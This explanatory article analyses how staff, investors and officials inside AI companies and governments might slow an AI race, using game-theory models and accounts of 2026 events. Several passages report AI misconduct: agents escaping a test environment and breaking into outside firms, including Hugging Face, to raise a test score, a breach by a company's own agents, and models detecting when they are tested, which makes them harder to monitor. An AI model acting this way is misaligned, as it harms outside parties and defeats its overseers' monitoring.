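# How Opposition Inside AI Companies and Governments Could Slow an AI Arms Race

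## The AI race and the groups inside each competitor

An AI arms race is a competition among companies or states to get more capable artificial intelligence first, in which each fears falling behind. Some writers use the phrase only for military systems such as autonomous weapons, but it also covers the contest to build the strongest general-purpose models, like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These models can write software, run experiments and do hours of work with little supervision.

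The companies and states in the AI race are made up of people who often disagree about how fast to go, though people discussing the race tend to treat each competitor as having a single view. A company includes researchers, managers, directors and investors, and a state includes ministries, legislators and local governments. People inside a company or country exert internal pressure when they push their own side towards restraint. Researchers have resigned or signed open letters, companies have held back their own models, and residents have fought the data centres that the models run on. Some of this pressure may slow the race, and some may only change which competitor is ahead.

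### Two races that feed each other

The frontier is the highest capability that any AI model has reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near it. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which compete for customers, staff and capital. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls this "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash" and thinks regulation could change its course, because rules shape what the market rewards.

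The race between states is mainly between the United States and China. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, both governments want AI so capable that it would give the winner a strategic advantage no rival could match. But Chatham House also finds that private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI development outside China's state-directed laboratories. An American president who wanted to slow the race with China would therefore have to slow companies that are also racing each other.

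Contracts link the race between companies to the race between governments. Governments buy AI systems for their armies and agencies. They also back data centre construction, as with Stargate, the venture that OpenAI and President Trump announced in 2025, which plans to invest $500 billion by 2029. The companies get money and political cover. A government may come to see a company's lead as a national asset, which would give it less reason to impose limits.

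Export controls add to the rivalry. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to keep its lead. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) reports that China responded by limiting its own exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chipmaking, and by announcing a $47.5 billion fund for its domestic chip industry in May 2024. Some company heads want the controls as much as officials do. The controls hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports them. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released strong models in early 2025, he wrote that the controls had become "even more existentially important" (quoted in ChinaTalk).

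Werner complains that American companies tell Washington a rival will not stop, to win support and avoid unwelcome rules, while Chinese officials hear the argument too. Officials who believe it have a reason to speed up, and when they do, the companies seem to have been right. This loop is plausible, but it cannot be the full explanation. The 2024 fund was China's third round of state investment in chips within a decade, so heavy spending there began before American laboratories started making this argument.

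Companies say much the same about each other. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* refers in its title to the standard game-theory model of this problem.

### Who can push, and with what

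Researchers and engineers have skills that companies pay highly for, and they can withhold them by quitting or refusing a project. They can also speak out in public. Many want AI to advance quickly because they enjoy the science or expect AI to cure diseases, and many own shares in their employer. They are also among the first to see a model misbehave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how hiring spreads their preferences from one company to another. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. His account is less reliable because he is a chief executive describing his own company's good influence, but a company that keeps losing candidates for a stated reason does have cause to act on it.

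Managers decide how to divide the computing power, when to start training models and when to release them. They are responsible for both revenue and accidents. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and long a leading proponent of acceleration, said a 2026 security breach by the company's own AI agents forced it to pause model training. Directors oversee the managers and can dismiss a chief executive. Investors and lenders supply the money for chips and buildings. Chatham House cites industry estimates of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026. People with that much at stake usually want growth, but some would rather spend less if they fear a lawsuit, a disaster or a bubble.

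Government ministries grant export licences, buy AI systems and investigate security risks. A defence ministry may want the newest model quickly, while officials in charge of cybersecurity want it tested first. Legislators can write binding rules or forbid others to write them. They hear from worried voters and from firms that promise jobs, and the pressure on them does not always favour caution. Chatham House notes that France and Germany lobbied successfully to weaken the European Union's requirements for general-purpose models. Local governments have no say over how anyone trains a model, but they often control land use and building permits. A data centre brings them tax revenue along with demands on power and water.

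None of these groups has a fixed position, and Amodei is the clearest example. In January 2026, as Semafor reported, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By November he was describing a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but still asking for a slower pace. Meanwhile, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an outside estimate that his company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

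When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would again accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since a leading company gains from any rule that keeps competitors from overtaking it, but it does not show that the rule is bad. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but still objects to letting the industry police itself.

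On 29 September 2026, the White House promoted both AI safety and AI expansion. President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as a safety agreement. Trump also backed more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

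### How developers make a frontier model

What any of these people can delay depends on how a model is built. Development starts with research, in which staff test ideas on small models and use the results to decide which to test at a larger scale. It also requires computing power, which means many thousands of specialised chips in data centres with enough electricity to run them. Blocking a data centre can badly hurt a developer, though the effect usually comes months or years later and is smaller if the chips can go elsewhere.

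Pretraining comes next. It is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text piece by piece. Developers track a number called the loss. The loss on one piece of text is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average over many pieces the model has not seen before. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both are better. A model that always gives the right piece a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options.

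A pretrained model has broad knowledge but is hard to direct. In later training, mostly reinforcement learning, the developer gives it tasks and rewards good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, and that pretraining loss does not capture any of this. The gains can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their scores on a general capability index as 127 and 149. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore still let developers make their models much more capable through later training. Lorica adds, following Anthropic, that developers held at such a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

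After training a model, the developer tests it, uses it internally, and may then release it. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff were estimating how much a model named Claude Mythos Preview helped them, weeks before the company revealed in April that the model existed. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse and costs the company sales, but it does not necessarily slow research, because the staff can keep using the model to build its successor.

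### Why speed became an issue in 2026

That last possibility is called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which can then speed up the next round of development. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Some people use the term only for cases where AI designs and trains its successor with no human help.

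Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a test where models try to make a small AI training program run faster, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speedup.

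The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice. Its best model suggested a better step than the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. People still chose which problems to work on, and Anthropic said that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick thought the company's account contained "some marketing" and much sincere belief.

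Amdahl's law also limits how much AI can speed up the process while people still do part of the work. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times faster while people do the remaining 20% at their old speed. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become such a bottleneck. People who can insist on that review therefore have some influence over the pace, at least until a company decides that AI can do the reviewing too.

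Faster progress mattered because safety work did not automatically speed up with it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. And in July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-hosting firm Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei feared that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. That forecast is his own, but the worry that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control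 them was much more widely held. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

### What would count as slowing down

Pace means how fast the capabilities of the best models rise over time, not how often companies release products. Pacing means deliberately limiting that rise without stopping development, whereas a pause is a complete halt to a defined part of the work, for a stated time or until some condition is met. People often confuse the two. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, but Anthropic had written that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause, and that the company expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

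Internal pressure can most easily change what a company or an official says, or get them to sign a voluntary accord. Such statements are easy to reverse, but they can make later action easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement because he thought it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Changing a contract goes further. A developer might turn down a customer or set conditions on what the customer may do. This changes who uses AI and for what purpose, but capability research may continue unaffected, especially if another supplier takes the work.

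A delay at one company sets that company back, as interrupted training did at OpenAI, but it does not necessarily slow the frontier. The frontier slows only when the best model anywhere improves less quickly than it otherwise would have. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six. If the rival keeps its speed, the frontier stands still for roughly two months, and then the rival moves it forward. Anthropic similarly says that a pause by a single company would mostly change who the front-runner is. Progress can also accelerate while some pressure is holding it back, so faster progress does not show that the pressure had no effect.

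Judging any of this requires a lasting measure of AI capability, but models reach the top of most single tests within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 such tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, Epoch can work out how hard each test is relative to the others and give models higher scores for doing well on the harder ones. In simplified form, a model of capability *C* should score 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))) on a test of difficulty *D*, where *a* describes how sharply results improve when *C* is near *D*. When *C* equals *D*, the expected result is 50%.

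Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and a version of GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. A score of 150 therefore does not mean 15% more intelligence than 130. Measuring the pace of progress requires plotting the best score against time. The index also cannot rank a model that a company keeps private and never tests in public.

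Outsiders need figures from inside the companies to judge how fast AI development is moving there. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. Independent checks are harder to get. When the evaluation group METR examined how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that the details could accelerate other AI developers.

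## How pressure inside one competitor changes a race

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races in which going faster makes a disaster more likely. The models leave out most of what happens inside real companies and governments, but they are simple enough that a reader can change one thing, such as how hard one competitor's own people push it to slow down, and work out how its rivals would respond.

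### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. This risk depends only on the winner's safety level, because the other teams never finish their AIs.

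A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The smaller *μ* is, the less ability decides the race and the more easily a team can win by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also runs an extra risk of *ε* in the one race in *n* that it would have won anyway, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then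 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which reaches zero when *μ* is as large as *en*.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/*K* when *x* is below *K* and complete safety when *x* is above *K*, where *K* = *en* − *e* + 1. Weak teams therefore take the largest risks. The chance of disaster is 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)*K*) when *μ* is below *K*, and *K*^*n*/((*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*) when *μ* is above *K*.

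When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader only has to worry about the team right behind it. If it leads by Δ, it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety (*s* = 1) if Δ is above *e*. At that level, the second team would have to take so much risk to overtake the leader that it wouldn't be worthwhile. The chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when *μ* is below *e*. When *μ* is larger, the formula also includes the term (*μ* − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*), which is added to the rest.

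With *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

Reducing enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. For example, when enmity (*e*) is 0.5 and the importance of capability (*μ*) is 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

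The result on information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams that know nothing are the safest, since they cannot tell whether cutting corners would win them the race. A leader that can see a rival just behind it knows that it would. (When enmity and *μ* are both low, though, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only about themselves.)

The paper doesn't consider a case in which staff hold back one team, but its rules can be used to work one out. If two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, both know this, and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader's staff then refuse to work at any level below 0.5, the leader's score drops to 1.0, the second team can win with safety just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to about 80%. If the staff hold out for 0.9 instead, the second team can win with safety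 just under 0.6, and the chance falls to about 40%. The leader loses either way. Weak pressure raises the risk because the winning rival is less careful than the leader would have been, while strong pressure lowers it by letting the rival win with more safety, provided the rival can see that the leader is holding back.

### Adding luck and unequal caution

The better team sometimes loses a real race, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time when *m* = 5 and 98% when *m* = 20. Disaster usually becomes more likely as *m* rises, because giving up the same amount of safety improves a state's odds by more.

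Luck also changes the finding on information. When *m* is low, states that know each other's capabilities run less risk than states that know only their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show the danger of guessing a rival's capabilities. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States, believing it was far behind, built quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40.

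Their closest result to one-sided pressure concerns states that differ in how much they fear a disaster. When the states' average fear rises, the expected safety of the race rises or stays the same. This suggests that frightening one government is better than frightening neither. But a careful state cuts more corners against a careless rival than it would against another careful state, so part of the gain disappears.

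### How much pressure it takes

A simpler example shows when a developer would stop racing altogether. Suppose that two developers get 3 each if both slow down and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down.

If internal pressure reduces each developer's payoff from racing by *k*, the outcome depends on the size of *k*. When *k* = 1.5 for both, a developer facing a slow rival gets 2.5 by racing and 3 by slowing, while a developer facing a fast rival gets 0.5 by racing and 0 by slowing. Each does best by matching the other, so mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable. When *k* = 2.5 for both, racing yields 1.5 against a slow rival and −0.5 against a fast one, so slowing is always better.

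Pressure on only one developer achieves much less, because the other still races whatever the first does. If the first developer feels *k* = 1.5, it gets 0.5 from racing and 0 from slowing alone, so both race. If it feels *k* = 2.5, it gets −0.5 from racing, so it slows while its rival races. With these payoffs, a developer will slow alongside a rival only if it feels more than 1 unit of pressure, and will slow alone only if it feels more than 2.

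Between those two levels, the more pressure a developer faces, the less it needs to trust its rival before slowing down. If it thinks its rival will slow with probability *q*, slowing yields 3*q* on average and racing yields 2*q* + 2 − *k*, so it should slow when *q* is above 2 − *k*. The probability that its rival will slow must be more than 80% at *k* = 1.2, but only more than 20% at *k* = 1.8.

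*k* includes only the costs that a developer can avoid by slowing. If protesters would blockade a company just as much after it slowed, the blockade gives it no reason to slow.

Some company heads describe themselves as in the middle position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements are weak evidence, because a company head can make them without intending to pause. In the paper's model, firms that trust each other too little race until disaster strikes, even though each would stop if the other did. Visible dissent inside a company might help by giving its rival some evidence that the company really could stop.

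The danger itself can also have some of the same effect as *k*. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α* and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is the top speed of AI development. When the disaster rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), only racing is stable. Between that threshold and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both stable. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, a race at full speed is no longer stable.

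With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a disaster rate of 0.9, with a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again. If the rival races throughout, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start. Fairly mild internal pressure would therefore be enough to make it slow down. The firms in this model count a disaster only as lost profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

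In other models, fear of catastrophe is less likely to slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the market is big enough, firms race to artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like ability) even though reaching it has negative expected value. A company that expects its rival to cause the disaster anyway may see little point in holding back. A harm the company would suffer only if it raced, such as losing its best researchers, gives it a separate reason to slow down.

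Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of restraint by one of three competing companies. All three start by spending half their computing power on capability research, and they face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one company cuts its share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three cut to 0.06%, the chance falls to 6%. One company's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

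These figures are illustrative, and 75% is the top of the range that Gan considers. The rivals could also respond in the opposite way. When one of three equally fast companies slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each company would keep whether or not it wins, and speed up if the prize is worth less than that.

The companies in Gan's model race partly because each counts only a third of the danger that its research adds. If every company counted all the danger it adds but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. Employees could push managers to do this, but the risk would fall that far only if they succeeded at every company.

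### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can put pressure on an organisation. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When people leave, the organisation loses money or labour, but its managers may not learn what is wrong. Managers can learn this from complaints, though they can also ignore them. Complaints from people who could easily leave have more influence, because managers want to keep those people.

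But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. The most demanding customers switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest, and public money covered the lost income. An AI company with plenty of investors' money could likewise have little reason to change after its most worried researchers leave.

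Loyalty keeps people inside for longer but does not always make them effective. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as the house dissenters and could discount their objections as predictable. He also pointed out that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose harm reaches everyone. A researcher who quits an AI company is still exposed to whatever it builds, and so has a reason to keep arguing from outside.

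### Bargaining with opposition at home

Pressure inside a government also affects which agreements it can sign. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a two-level game. Negotiators have to reach a deal with each other, and each must also get it past legislators, ministries and voters at home. Putnam called the set of deals that would pass at home a negotiator's win-set, and two sides can agree only on a deal that is in both win-sets.

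Suppose two governments are negotiating how many months to hold back new training. The first can get approval at home for 2 to 8 months and the second for 6 to 12, so they can agree on 6 to 8. If cautious legislators in the second country reject anything under 7 months, the governments can only agree on 7 or 8, and the legislators have ruled out the shortest delay. If the legislators insist on at least 9, there is no deal and both countries keep racing. People who want a slowdown can therefore block one by demanding too long a delay, just as opponents can block one by rejecting any delay. Supporters of a slowdown can also make a deal easier. If voters in the first country would punish their government for failing to reach a deal, it might accept up to 10 months, which would make a deal possible even with the 9-month minimum.

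Putnam's main case was the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise. Some people in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but they were too weak to get it without the extra support the summit gave them. An American official who favours limits on AI might likewise have a better chance of getting them adopted if China were offering limits in return.

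### The replacement objection

Sceptics of resignations and refusals say that somebody else will do the work and worry about it less. They can be right even when leaving does cause a delay. For example, a team of ten researchers might include four who would oppose an unsafe launch. If two of the four resign, and after six months the company replaces them with people who would not object, the company loses one researcher-year of work but permanently halves the opposition inside the team.

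A company can replace researchers who leave only if good candidates are available. If it hires them from a rival, the rival then has the vacancy, and the industry recovers only when newcomers learn the job. That can take a while because experienced frontier researchers are scarce. The shortage may not last, however, because AI models now do much of the engineering at these companies, and a manager may be able to give a departing researcher's work to them.

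The four researchers in the example could also have threatened to leave together before doing so, which might have delayed the launch and let them keep their jobs. The objection is strongest against people who quietly leave, one at a time, from jobs that many others can do. It is much weaker when a whole group makes a specific demand and the company cannot quickly replace them.

A race between companies can also become safer when one drops out. In the Armstrong model with *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 and every capability known, going from three teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 53% to 42%. If a new team takes the empty place, the chance goes back to 53%. The model treats all teams as equally careful. If the team that dropped out was the most careful of the three, the race could become more dangerous than before.

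### The follower objection

If the leader slows down alone, its rivals may overtake it, and *Who Can Say No* (2026) warns that this would leave the world no safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes the view that a government should avoid slowing its own developers and try to slow everyone else's. American officials have used the same reasoning about China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) supports part of this reasoning, finding that a country that holds back alone is left exposed to foreign progress and that domestic pacing rules can raise global risk.

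The main reply is that followers depend on leaders. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. There is good evidence of copying. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

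The leader in a race reveals something to its rivals even when it keeps its methods secret. OpenAI said little about how o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, worked when it released the model in September 2024. But rivals now knew that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Rivals can also learn through spying. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that espionage sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two.

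A simple calculation tests this reply. Suppose the leader gains 10 points of capability a year, while the follower gains 6 from its own research plus half the gap between them from copying. The gap settles at 8 points, where copying adds 4 points a year and both gain 10. If the leader slows to 7, the gap shrinks towards 2 and the follower slows towards 7 as well. If the leader slows to 3, the follower overtakes it, as the objection predicts, but the frontier then advances at 6 points a year instead of 10.

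The result depends on how fast the follower could advance without copying the leader. If it could manage 9 points a year that way, slowing the leader would achieve very little. Arbel and Tokson think that o1 shifted the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese companies can innovate for themselves, and this makes such a high speed more plausible. They also cite leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines that lasted for decades because rivals could not easily copy the manufacturing skill. Where copying is that hard, the follower's speed depends less on the leader's, but the leader is also further ahead and can slow for longer before anyone passes it.

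Narrowing the gap between two competitors can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on how hostile they are and how capable the one behind is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind avoids the risky technology until it catches up, so closing the gap adds danger. If they are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it takes the risk while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up, so closing the gap reduces danger.

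## Resignations, hiring and open letters by AI staff

In the models of the previous section, *k* stood for the penalty that a developer's own staff can impose for racing. AI researchers are unusually well placed to impose one. In 2019 Demis Hassabis told researchers who disliked what a company was doing to "vote with their feet", because they were in short supply. Belfield (2020) opens *Activism by the AI Community* with that remark, then asks why AI staff had won several disputes with their employers and whether they could keep winning.

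### Why researchers have bargaining power

Belfield borrows a definition of bargaining power from labour economics, as one side's ability to impose losses on the other for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing its own. AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year at the time. They have savings and other offers, so quitting hurts them less than it hurts most employees. Their employer struggles to replace them, and its products need constant upkeep. Companies that sell to the public also have more to fear from bad publicity than companies with a few large clients, and Belfield contrasts Google with the data firm Palantir on this point.

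Suppose some staff want to delay a launch, which would cost the company $100 million, and each researcher who quits would cost it $5 million in recruitment and lost work. The company would save money by agreeing to the delay only if it expected more than 20 researchers to quit otherwise. A single resignation would not be enough unless it brought other costs, such as bad publicity or further departures.

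Researchers therefore need to act together, and Belfield thinks a shared professional culture helped them do it. He calls them an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and what policy should follow. They went to the same few conferences, published on the same free sites and could agree on a demand quickly. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end a rule that forced full-time staff to take complaints to private arbitrators. Google also announced that year that it would not renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after thousands of its staff objected.

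Employers also had advantages, because few technology workers belonged to unions and non-disclosure agreements kept many people quiet even after they left. Two anonymous Google employees who circulated a letter against another project complained that opposing each bad idea as it came up was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

Belfield expected some of the researchers' advantages to shrink. Universities were training more of them, and newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might feel less loyalty to each other. Companies might also move from research to implementation, which requires more common skills. But demand for researchers could grow as fast as supply, and estimates of the talent pool ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, so it was hard to say how scarce researchers were.

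Five years later, Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argued that these workers had become geopolitical actors. In her account, governments increasingly depend on powerful AI companies and have less reason to constrain them, so the people who build the systems are one of the remaining checks. But Reis also cited signs that staff had resisted their employers less in recent years, even as the companies took on more military work. The position paper presents no new data and proposes only that researchers help design tools for thinking about the political effects of their own work.

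One explanation for the quieter period is that jobs across the technology industry had become less secure. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 44 American organisers, describes mass layoffs and growing retaliation. Many foreign staff hold H-1B visas, which tie their right to stay to their employer. The interviewees included customer support and logistics workers, so their experience is a poor guide to that of sought-after AI researchers. But highly paid researchers can also depend on their employer for a visa.

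### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

People had been leaving AI companies over safety for years before 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported a cluster of public departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in one week of February. Most got far less attention than the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who left Anthropic on 8 September and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. The thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 announcement that he was leaving OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

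Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so his departure took away some of the labour that makes models more capable. When a safety researcher quits, by contrast, the company may become less careful without slowing down. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry, so he did not take his skills to a rival.

Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but raced anyway because they believed no competitor would behave as responsibly as they would. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon considered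 the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also did not think private companies should decide alone whether to build such systems.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because people under pressure to race end up cutting corners or skipping steps in oversight. He also said models had become harder to monitor because they could now detect when someone was testing them. He described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China among people who wanted a reason to push ahead. His resignation is therefore better evidence about incentives than about any particular breach, and as Gizmodo noted, he acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets.

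He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of its shares. According to Fortune (2026), this protected him from the charge of profiting from the company he was criticising. He still held shares in OpenAI, so the protection was incomplete, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly.

Two colleagues who stayed backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. The clearest effect of Coxon's resignation is that it seems to have made these two colleagues speak more bluntly, at least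 for a few days, whereas Hirschman worried that exit drains an organisation of its critics.

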